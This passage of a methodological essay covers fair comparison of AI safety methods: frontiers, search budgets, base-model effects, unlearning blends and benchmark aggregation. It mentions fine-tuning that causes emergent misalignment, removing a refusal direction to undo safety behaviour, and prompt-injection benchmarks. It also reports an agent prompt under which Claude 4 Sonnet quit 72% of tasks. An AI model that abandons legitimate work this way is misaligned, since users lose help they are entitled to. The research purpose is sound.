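Some methods have no strength setting, so they appear on the plot as a single point, which lowers their hypervolume. If A2 were method A's only configuration in the six-point example, A's hypervolume would be 304, compared with 332 for method B's two points, even though neither of B's points dominates A2. It makes more sense to check whether the other method can match the single point's capability with better safety, or its safety with better capability. A later section does this for gradient projection, which researchers often show as a single point.

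Researchers can also reduce a method that does have a strength setting to one point by plotting only its best configuration. The plot then leaves out the ends of the method's curve, which might have been on the frontier.

### Pooling several variants under one name

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that a family of three methods forms a new frontier. Their training data teach a model a wanted and an unwanted trait at once. In one setup, the model learns to answer in French from examples that also give dangerous advice about extreme sports. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

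An inoculation adapter is a LoRA trained on the unwanted trait alone. Researchers attach it to the model and freeze it while they train a second LoRA on the mixed data. The combined model already shows the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second LoRA to learn it. They then deploy the model with only the second LoRA. The three variants are the plain adapter (IA), a gated adapter (GIA) that learns when to weaken the frozen LoRA, and a version with complementary gates on both LoRAs (CGIA).

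The baselines are inoculation prompting, described earlier, and three other methods. Preventative steering pushes the model's internal state towards the unwanted trait during training. CAFT removes directions linked to that trait from the internal state. KL regularisation penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on neutral text. Averaged over nine setups and five model families, the three adapter variants make up the whole frontier.

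The number of tries behind each point is important for judging this result:

| Method | Candidates per setup | Result in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | 3 prompts in four setups, 1 in five | best in each setup |
| Preventative steering | 3 steering vectors in four setups, 1 in five | best in each setup |
| KL regularisation | 3 penalty weights in all nine setups | best in each setup |
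| CAFT | 1 | that result |
| IA | 1 | that result |
| GIA and CGIA | number of tries not stated | one result each |

One of the three prompts was the best of ten rephrasings at bringing out misalignment. Riché and colleagues also tried two strengths of preventative steering and kept the one that worked better. They describe the plain adapter as the first version they tried, and did not choose it from several candidates, so a larger search cannot explain its advantage over these baselines. If anything, the baselines look slightly too good, because they chose the best one separately in each setup and the paper describes no separate data for that choice.

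Pooling is a more serious concern. The family contributes three points to the plot and each baseline only one, so the family is more likely to form the whole frontier by chance. If all seven methods were equally good and the two measures were independent, a given method would have a 2% chance of forming the whole frontier alone, while a family of three would have a 12% chance.

The selection rule also removes points that could have extended the baselines' frontier. Riché and colleagues rescale both traits to run from 0 to 1 and keep the candidate with the highest value of

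score = wanted trait − unwanted trait.

This rule selects settings by a plain sum, so a heavier KL penalty that suppresses the unwanted trait strongly could lose to a milder one and be missing from the plot. The strongly suppressing adapter variant stayed in the plot even though it retains less of the wanted trait. Plotting all three penalty weights and both steering strengths would have been a fairer comparison with the three adapter variants.

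Some comparisons do not depend on pooling. On average, GIA retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. But Riché and colleagues say the confidence intervals over the nine setups are too wide for firm conclusions beyond those setups. A summary of the work, *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, points out that three of the nine setups were designed to be hard for inoculation prompting, which lowers that baseline's average. The evidence supports the plain adapter as a promising way to suppress unwanted traits, but it does not establish how far the whole family moves the frontier. A developer also has to choose one variant before training, which Riché and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

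### Choosing by different rules

Even with the same number of candidates, methods can end up with unequal frontiers if researchers choose among the candidates by different rules. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compare five methods for making classifiers fairer. They measure unfairness by how much the share of positive predictions differs between two groups, such as men and women. They evaluate every method at ten trade-off settings, which avoids comparing a single point with a curve. But they use different rules to choose models on validation data:

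| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| GFB (their own method) | largest hypervolume |
| FairBayes | largest hypervolume |
| EPO | lowest weighted loss |
| YOTO | lowest loss |
| FairBiNN | none stated |

The main results are hypervolumes on test data, so the rule for GFB and FairBayes selects directly for the measure used to compare the methods. The other stated rules select for something related but different.

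Sakata and Fukuchi justify the exception for YOTO by the computation needed to measure its hypervolume. YOTO is a single network that takes the trade-off weight as an input, so each weight requires a separate pass over the validation data. They chose GFB and FairBayes using 50 trade-off settings. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, YOTO took about 1,770 seconds to train for 100 epochs and 5 seconds per weight to process the test set. If the validation set were the same size, testing 50 weights after every epoch would take about 25,000 seconds, or 14 times as long as the training. Their concern is therefore reasonable, but testing ten weights after every tenth epoch would take only about 500 seconds. Choosing all the methods by validation loss would also have removed most of the mismatch with almost no extra computation.

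The average hypervolumes over five runs were:

| Dataset | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

The comparison between GFB and FairBayes is the most reliable because the same rule was applied to both. GFB has the higher average on all four datasets. GFB's lead over YOTO is larger, at 0.11 to 0.21, but these results cannot show how much of it comes from the rule.

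Sakata and Fukuchi also report an inverted hypervolume, which takes into account the poor points that a frontier leaves out. It is the area between the ideal corner of the plot and all of a method's points, so lower is better. FairBiNN beats GFB on ordinary hypervolume for UTKFace and COMPAS, but GFB beats FairBiNN on the inverted measure for every dataset. On UTKFace, GFB scores 0.101 and FairBiNN 0.258. FairBiNN trains a new model for each trade-off setting, and some of those models are very good while others are poor. Adding a point can never lower the inverted hypervolume, so the measure can penalise a method for covering a wider range of trade-offs.

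In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and chose configurations on either validation data or test data. Choosing on test data gave all 40 model designs an advantage over choosing on validation data, and on four benchmarks this advantage was detectable with at most three configurations. But when they chose every model on test data, the rankings barely changed. Every model had 30 configurations, so this result supports using the same rule for every method when budgets are equal. It does not show that the bias would cancel if one method had 10 configurations and another had 100.

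### Do only the best points matter?

One could reasonably object that a comparison should show the best points, because users tune their models too. A developer who tries a hundred configurations and ships one has little use for the average one. That developer is better off with a method that responds well to tuning, or that varies so much that a careful search finds an excellent configuration. Judging methods by their averages would hide this advantage.

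The objection is right about which points matter, but it does not justify searching more for one method than for another. A developer who can run a hundred tries should compare the best of a hundred for each method, and one who can run only five should compare the best of five. The better method may differ between the two cases. Neither developer can learn which method to choose by comparing the best of a hundred for one method with the best of ten for another.

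One solution is to fix the search budget in advance. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives each optimizer 100 trials on two tasks and 50 on two others, using shortened training runs. It then retrains each winner at full length with three seeds and reports the average final result. It never reports the best point along a training run, because that would mean selecting on the evaluation data.

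Equal budgets are hard to define. Giving each method the same number of trials favours methods whose trials use more computation, while giving each the same computing time favours methods with fast code. Systems can also apply the same time limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that automatically choose and tune models. Two treated the time budget as a strict limit, while the third used it only to decide whether to begin another round. The paper recommends reporting the time each system actually used.

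### Expected best result against budget

A curve of the expected best result at each budget lets readers choose the budget that applies to them. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate this curve from a single random search, without training any more models. If a search has produced N validation scores, the estimated best result of n trials is

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

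where the sum runs over the different scores v, and P is the share of the N scores that satisfy the condition. The term in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased, and they derived an unbiased one. The biased estimate allows the same trial to be drawn more than once, which makes the estimated best score too low on average. The unbiased estimate avoids this by averaging over sets of different trials.

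Suppose five trials of a steady method give safety scores of 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84, and five trials of a variable method give 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The unbiased estimates are:

| Trials | Steady method | Variable method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| 5 | 84.0 | 90.0 |

For two trials of the variable method, the original formula gives 80.6 instead of 82.0. A plot of the best scores would show only that the variable method wins by 90 to 84, but the curve also shows that the steady method is the better choice for a developer with one or two trials. These estimates are rough because each method has only five trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for such curves, which help readers judge whether an apparent crossing is real.

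Dodge and colleagues found real comparisons in which the better method changed with the budget. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. Another experiment compared ways to represent words for a classifier. Simple word vectors were best when less than two hours were available, fixed features from a language model between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning those features at ten days. An earlier paper had found fixed features better than fine-tuning, which was true only for part of this range.

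Language-model training can show the same pattern. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) tests a method that spends part of its computing budget on building and checking candidate models, and the rest on ordinary training. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method had the lowest average score of those compared when run at 0.8 times its default budget, and the highest at the default budget and above. Its default budget was 23.7% larger than the baseline's, so comparing the two at their defaults would have given the method more computing time.

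For a safety-capability frontier, researchers can replace the best score with the hypervolume, or with the best safety above a capability floor. They draw n configurations from each sweep at random, compute the result, and average over many draws. For the six configurations in the earlier example, the average hypervolumes are:

| Configurations | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 254 |
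| 2 | 314 | 332 |
| 3 | 356 | – |
| 4 | 384 | – |

Method A has the higher hypervolume, 384 to 332, when each method uses its whole sweep, but method B leads at every budget that both methods have. Random draws are somewhat unfair to a planned sweep, because a researcher with only two runs would choose well-separated strength settings. For example, the pair A1 and A2 has a hypervolume of 344, higher than B's 332. When a sweep contains several checkpoints per run, drawing whole runs is also better than drawing individual checkpoints, since a run takes far more compute than an extra checkpoint.

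These calculations require the scores from every run in the sweep, but papers often don't report even how many runs there were. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range searched.

When published methods had unequal numbers of trials, readers can still draw a conclusion if the method with fewer trials wins, because giving it more would not reverse the result. If the method with more trials wins, the advantage could come from the method, the extra trials or both. In several setups, the plain inoculation adapter outperformed baselines that had more trials, so giving it more would not reverse those results, though this conclusion holds only as far as its wide confidence intervals allow. Trial counts also don't capture every advantage,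 because years of experience with a popular method may already have narrowed its search to good settings.

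## Comparing methods with different starting models and strengths

Even with exact scores and equal search budgets, one method's frontier may lie further out than another's because researchers started from a better base model. Two methods may also cover different parts of the trade-off, leaving no shared level of capability at which to compare them.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much the base model can matter. It compares refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply with a request or to refuse it, with safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The comparison uses two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair share an architecture, pretraining data and training recipe, and differ only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking,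 also differ in architecture, data and overall capability.

| Safe-completion model against refusal-trained model | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on malicious prompts | about equal | 10 points higher |
| Safety on biological-risk prompts | about equal | higher |
| Safety as rated by people | 0.90 against 0.87 | 0.90 against 0.85 |
| Helpfulness comparisons won | 53% against 30% | 56% against 32% |

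People preferred the safe-completion model's helpfulness by a similar margin in both pairs, so the training method probably explains that gain. Much of the safety gain appears only in the production pair, and a reader who saw only that pair would attribute all of it to the method. The method may explain part of this extra gain, since Yuan and colleagues suggest that it suits stronger models especially well. But the production models also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect.

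Base models with equal capability scores can still differ in safety, so matching them on capability does not guarantee the same starting point. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of 40 models, found that models with similar scores on general-knowledge and science tests differed in safety by developer. Across all 40, the correlation between capability and misalignment was only −0.16.

Methods run at different strengths are hard to compare even when they share a base model. Suppose researchers ran one method only at mild settings, with capability between 68 and 72, and another only at strong settings, with capability between 50 and 56. If the stronger settings are also safer, every point could be on the combined frontier, but the plot wouldn't show which method is better at a capability of 60.

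### Unprocessing

Research on fair classification offers the fullest demonstration of both problems. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied models that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a household has a high income. The models can make more mistakes about some racial groups than about others. A standard fairness goal, equalized odds, requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. The violation is the smallest r for which

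|P(Ŷ = 1 | group a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group b, Y = y)| ≤ r

for every pair of groups and for y = 0 and 1, where Y is the true answer and Ŷ the prediction. In this setting, accuracy takes the place of capability and a low violation takes the place of safety.

The simplest remedy is postprocessing. A classifier gives each person a score and predicts "yes" if the score is above a threshold. Postprocessing keeps the scores and sets a separate threshold for each group. Hundreds of papers proposed more elaborate methods that supposedly improved on it. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of these comparisons had the two faults above. The more elaborate methods often used different base models and usually reduced the violation only partly, while researchers typically set the postprocessing thresholds for exact equality.

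Unprocessing removes the difference in base models. It works as follows:

1. Take a model trained with a fairness method and keep its scores.
2. Choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This gives the model's unconstrained counterpart.
3. Do the same for every other model, and keep the one whose counterpart is most accurate.
4. Postprocess that one model at every permitted violation, from zero upwards.

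Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary model | 82% | 0.30 |
| A, postprocessed to exact equality | 76% | 0 |
| B, trained with a fairness method | 79% | 0.10 |
| B, unprocessed | 81% | 0.28 |
| A, postprocessed to B's violation | 80% | 0.10 |

Unprocessing shows that A has better underlying scores than B, 82% to 81%. A is also more accurate than B when its thresholds are set to allow the same violation. This isn't apparent from the first three rows, where no row dominates another and B seems to offer a useful compromise.

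### A test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 algorithms: four standard learners on their own and 16 pairings of a learner with one of five fairness methods. They trained every algorithm with 50 random draws of hyperparameters on each dataset, which made 1,000 models per dataset. They used five prediction tasks from US census data, each once with four racial groups and once with two, plus a medical survey. These 11 evaluations required 11,000 models.

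They unprocessed all the models on validation data, picked the most accurate one, and postprocessed it at a series of allowed violation levels spaced 0.01 apart. On test data, the resulting curve matched or dominated all 1,000 models on every dataset, within 95% confidence intervals. The census datasets have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, so the standard error of a test accuracy on these is at most about 0.1 points. The medical survey is much smaller, and its intervals are wide.

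On two of the five main census tasks, the chosen model was an ordinary gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, so training only the 50 ordinary machines would have led to the same choice. On the other three, the chosen model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that those methods helped by producing more accurate scores, since unprocessing would not otherwise give an accurate unconstrained model. A fairness method can therefore be worth running even if threshold adjustment handles the trade-off. Extra computation may partly explain the more accurate scores, because one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary machine.

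Their result has a theoretical basis. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible under squared error, postprocessing is close to the best possible way to equalize error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on tables of census data. Other researchers have constructed cases in which postprocessing is not optimal, but no such case appeared among the 11,000 models. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for predicting numbers, which is that practitioners can concentrate on improving the ordinary model and then postprocess it.

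Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes one text dataset, BiasBios, and varies how much unfairness is permitted instead of enforcing exact equality. However, classification is much simpler than a language model's behaviour.

### What carries over to language models

Separating the base model from the strength of the intervention also applies directly to safety methods, and unprocessing works for some of them. For example, if a filter blocks answers above a risk score, researchers can move the threshold or switch the filter off without changing the model. They can also adjust or switch off Karnik and Bansal's steering method, which doesn't change the weights.

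Unprocessing resets a threshold but keeps the scores that the fairness method produced. Safety training has no exact inverse of this kind. It changes the weights that also store the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate threshold to reset. Detaching a LoRA recovers the source model exactly, but it also removes anything else the LoRA learned.

The raw pretrained model is a poor substitute for a version of the model without safety constraints because it often cannot follow instructions or hold a coherent conversation. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead removes a direction in the model associated with refusal, without further training. This approximately undoes refusal, but it may not undo other safety behaviour, such as checking before deleting a file.

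The rule of starting from the most accurate model may not hold for language models either. It depends on that model remaining the best at every level of fairness. No comparable theorem covers language models, and Watts and colleagues found that base models with similar losses can differ greatly in how much they forget during fine-tuning.

Blending weights is the closest practical counterpart to postprocessing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

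θ_mixed = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

They choose the largest α that preserves a set share of the model's performance on the material to keep, then compare methods by how much unwanted material remains. They measure this by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word.

Before blending, gradient ascent had erased nearly all of the material to forget and the material to keep, while NPO, Zhang and colleagues' method, had kept more of both. Blending made it possible to compare methods that differ in this way. The table gives results for unlearning a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GD combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the material to keep, and KL combines it with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that material.

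| Method | Extraction strength, material to keep | Extraction strength, material to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| KL | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| GD | 0.777 | 0.098 |

With properly tuned penalty weights, the older gradient-ascent variants removed more than NPO at the same level of retention. In other rows of the results, retention is matched less closely, and differs enough to account for part of the gap between methods. GD's lead also disappears on rephrased questions, where all three methods have an extraction strength of about 0.12 on the material to forget and NPO retains slightly more of the other material. The procedure also compares blended models, so it can disadvantage a method whose weights blend badly.

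Blending can also be a strong method in its own right. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how training on human preferences makes a model forget earlier skills such as translation. They averaged the weights from before and after this training, varying the proportions. The resulting frontier was better than those of nearly all the other methods they tried, which included early stopping, weight penalties and LoRA.

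### Moving along a trade-off or shifting it outward

A method moves a model along a trade-off if it increases safety by giving up capability at the usual rate. It shifts the trade-off outward if it achieves more safety at the same capability. Both can produce a new point on the frontier, so a new point alone doesn't show an outward shift.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), for example, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but leave out something important, such as the new dose when the agent is told to increase a patient's medication. A safe agent looks for the missing information or asks for it rather than guessing. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

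Plaut trained four source models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Each went through five training sequences with DPO:

- safety only
- helpfulness only
- safety, then helpfulness
- helpfulness, then safety
- both at once, using the average of the two scores

Each sequence used two values of β, 0.05 and 0.1, and the lower value lets the model move further from its starting point. Each of three seeds split the tasks differently into 72 for training and 72 for testing. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored the original data. If a model was trained on one evaluator's preferences, the other gave the final scores, so the model could not gain by learning the quirks of its own evaluator. Averaging over seeds and evaluators left 40 points.

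Plaut plotted each point as a change from its source model. The changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Repeating the study with larger LoRA matrices gave an R² of 0.75. A line fitted to the published scores has a slope of about −0.9, so each additional point of safety typically came with a loss of about 0.9 points of helpfulness. R² is still about 0.67 without the eight configurations trained only on helpfulness, so the pattern does not depend only on the contrast between models with and without safety training.

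The scores for Phi 4, averaged over both evaluators, show what movement along a trade-off looks like:

| Training | β | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | – | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 2.17 | 2.21 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| Safety only | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.38 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.05 | 1.98 | 2.39 |
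| Safety only | 0.05 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| Both at once | 0.05 | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Both at once | 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.23 |

Three different training sequences reached a safety of about 2.4 with almost the same helpfulness. A paper that reported only the source model and one of these configurations could present that configuration as a new frontier point, even though the other two sequences did about as well. Training on both goals at once did worse for this model, and other configurations dominate both results from that method.

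GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied training examples, achieved a better combination, averaging 2.54 on helpfulness and 2.35 on safety. An agent can score well on both by using its tools to gather information before it acts.

Five of the 40 configurations beat their source model on both measures, but by no more than 0.16 points on either. Relying on a single evaluator can make the gains look much larger. Phi 4, trained on helpfulness and then safety with β = 0.1, gained 0.10 points of helpfulness and 0.72 of safety when GPT-5 mini scored it. The same sequence, trained on GPT-5 mini's preferences and scored by Qwen, gained 0.88 points of safety but lost 0.86 of helpfulness.

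### Why plot changes from the source model

Raw scores can make one method look like two methods of different quality. These are the results of safety-only training with β = 0.1, as scored by Qwen:

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 2.67 | 1.94 | 1.78 | 2.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.36 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 2.49 |

After training, the two models are equally safe, but Phi 4 is 0.64 points more helpful. If the rows had come from two papers with different methods, Phi 4's method would appear far better. But Phi 4 lost 0.73 points of helpfulness and gained 0.72 of safety, while Llama lost 1.06 and gained 1.05. Both models lost about one point of helpfulness for each point of safety they gained, so Phi 4's final advantage comes from its better starting scores.

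Base models still differ after their starting scores are subtracted. Across all ten configurations and both evaluators, Llama lost 0.95 points of helpfulness for each point of safety it gained, while the other three models lost between 0.49 and 0.58. A method tested only on Llama would therefore look worse than the same method tested only on Qwen. Any error in a base model's starting score also shifts all of that model's changes by the same amount. A developer deciding which model to ship still needs the raw scores, because they describe the final model that people will use.

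### What else could explain the line

The line could reflect a real conflict between safety and helpfulness in these tasks, but Plaut leaves other explanations open, including a general limitation of DPO and a shortage of data. The data for training on both goals at once contained only 2,093 and 3,580 preference pairs for the two evaluators, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and no models near the state of the art, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

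Weak helpfulness training may also have limited what the experiment could find. The paper's main result is that 84% of the safety gain remained after later training on helpfulness, measured against models trained on helpfulness alone. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but has not ruled it out. In the published scores, averaged over the four models, training on helpfulness alone left helpfulness almost unchanged, and training on helpfulness after safety training raised it by only about 0.14 points. Most of the movement along the line therefore came from safety training, and more effective helpfulness training might have reached points off the line.

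A prompt seems to have done better on the same benchmark. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that told agents to stop whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 points on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.2 points of safety and lost almost no helpfulness, although it quit 72% of the tasks.

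The two studies define helpfulness differently, so this apparent large outward shift may not be real. Bonagiri and colleagues told the evaluator to consider whether the agent explained why it could not finish and asked for what it needed. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the original helpfulness instructions because the safety and helpfulness measures overlapped. Baseline helpfulness for Llama 3.1 8B also differs, at 0.78 in Bonagiri and colleagues' study and 2.25 in Plaut's, although both used a version of Qwen 3 32B as evaluator. Testing the prompt and the trained models under the same evaluator instructions would show whether the prompt shifts the trade-off.

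### A procedure for a fair comparison

Researchers should start every method from the same base model weights, not just from models with the same capability score. Base models differ in how much helpfulness they lose, so it is better to repeat the comparison on several and report each separately. If a published method exists only on another base model, its results can show what that model achieved, but researchers cannot use them to rank the methods.

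The comparison should also include a simple baseline with adjustable strength, tuned as carefully as the new method. Depending on the task, this could be a prompt, a filter with a variable threshold, or a blend of the model's weights from before and after training.

Researchers can then compare the methods at matched capability by applying the same capability floor to each. Let S_A(c) be the safety of method A's safest configuration that meets a floor of c. Method A shifts the trade-off outward relative to method B over a range if S_A(c) is higher than S_B(c) throughout it. In the six-point example, the comparison looks like this for whole-number values of c:

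| Minimum capability | Best safety, method A | Best safety, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 89 | 90 |
| 62 to 66 | 89 | 86 |
| 67 to 68 | 80 | 86 |
| 69 to 70 | 80 | none |

Which method is better changes twice, so neither has the better trade-off throughout. Comparing methods at several levels of retained performance guards against choosing the level that favours a new method. *GRU* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, compares methods with 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance retained.

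Claims should stay within the capability range that both methods cover, which here is 61 to 68. Method A has a configuration with a safety of 93 at a capability of 60, and another with a capability of 70. Method B has no configurations at these capabilities, but perhaps only because nobody tried a stronger or milder setting. Researchers need to try such settings for method B before making claims outside the shared range.

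## What can be concluded when benchmarks disagree

A matched comparison needs one capability score and one safety score. Most papers report several benchmarks for each, and a method often wins on some and loses on others. Researchers can then check whether one method dominates across all the benchmarks, or combine the results into fewer scores. Both approaches have problems that aren't visible on a plot with two axes.

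### Dominance with many measures

Each added measure makes dominance rarer, because the dominant configuration has to be at least as good on that measure too. With independent random scores, a given configuration beats another on every measure in 1 of 4 comparisons when there are two measures, but in only 1 of 32 when there are five.

Let E(k, n) be the expected number of non-dominated configurations among n configurations with k independent measures. Then

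E(1, n) = 1, and E(k, n) = E(k − 1, 1)/1 + E(k − 1, 2)/2 + ... + E(k − 1, n)/n.

This follows from a recurrence in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021). The recurrence extends the earlier argument for two measures. When the configurations are sorted from best to worst on one measure, the one in place u is non-dominated if none of the u − 1 configurations above it beats it on all the other measures. The probability of this is E(k − 1, u)/u.

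For 20 configurations, the expected numbers are:

| Measures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dominated configurations | 1.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 19.7 |

Calling a method "Pareto-optimal" on ten benchmarks shows very little, since almost all of 20 random configurations would qualify. For large sweeps, Jacobovic and Zuk prove that the shift from few configurations qualifying to almost all of them comes when the number of measures passes the natural logarithm of the number of configurations. That threshold is about 3 measures for 20 configurations and about 6 for 480.

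Real benchmarks are not independent. If they all ranked the configurations identically, only one configuration would be non-dominated. If they conflicted, more would be non-dominated than in the table.

Some agent-safety benchmarks leave about as many models non-dominated as independent scores would. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compares 18 models on three of them. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of an agent's actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes. When the R-Judge score measures how well models recognise safe records, seven of the 18 models are non-dominated, and independent scores would give 6.9 on average.

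Llama 3.1 8B, one of the seven, has the best AgentHarm score (0.89), but it classified only 4% of the safe records as safe and resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions. Even its AgentHarm score may not reflect caution, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails also scores as safe.

Small sets of models can also suggest a trade-off between benchmarks that larger sets do not support. Among the first seven models in the study, the rank correlation between the R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64. Among all 18 it was +0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven had an absolute correlation of at least 0.5.

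Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a similar lack of agreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 means the rankings are identical and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

These benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Because they disagree, a score on one cannot replace a score on another.

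Benchmarks that test similar behaviour tend to agree on which models rank highest and lowest but disagree on the order of those in between. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under several combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 places, compared with 1.30 to 2.57 for the seven models in the middle, one of which varied by nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports the same pattern when only the wording of the judge's instructions changes. Competing safety methods often produce models with similar scores, so comparisons between them are the most likely to change with the benchmark.

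### Four ways to combine benchmarks

Researchers who want a single ranking have to combine the benchmarks. Suppose four configurations have these scores on three safety tests, with higher values better:

| Configuration | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Honesty | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 | 25 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 25 | 2.33 |
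| Q | 60 | 62 | 64 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60 | 3.00 |
| R | 78 | 74 | 46 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 46 | 2.67 |
| S | 92 | 20 | 66 | 59.3 | 49.5 | 20 | 2.00 |

No configuration dominates another, and each comes first under a different rule. P has the highest arithmetic mean because its two high scores offset its poor honesty score. R has the highest geometric mean, which penalises low scores more than the arithmetic mean does. Q has the best worst score. S has the best average rank because it comes first on two tests, and rank doesn't reflect how far behind it is on the third.

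The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the researchers report prompt injection out of 10 instead of 100, S has the highest arithmetic mean and P has the highest minimum score. The winners by geometric mean and average rank stay the same. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a geometric mean partly for this reason.

A geometric mean needs positive scores, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) avoids this by replacing any score below one billionth with one billionth, but a configuration with such a score still ranks near the bottom. This penalty may be appropriate when a method should improve every benchmark, as in Anthropic's study of automated researchers.

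Average rank has a different weakness. It depends on which other checkpoints are in the table, so a researcher could change the winner just by saving more bad ones. Suppose the researchers add two poor checkpoints with scores of (50, 30, 10) and (48, 28, 12). P, Q and R dominate both of them, but both beat S on prompt injection. S drops from fourth to sixth on that test, and its average rank worsens to 2.67. P's stays at 2.33, so P now wins.

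Average rank is hard to manipulate by training on the benchmarks. It gives the same order as mean win rate (the average share of rivals a model beats), as *fev-bench* (2025) points out. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on for a given model to top a leaderboard. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the arithmetic mean.

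The choice of rule often matters less in practice than in the four-configuration example. In *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle long texts, switching from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which tests 42 small models on images and text, switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean moved some models by up to ten places, although the overall rankings were similar. Once the scores exist, researchers can easily apply several rules and check whether their conclusion depends on which one they use.

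### An aggregate frontier and its ten benchmarks

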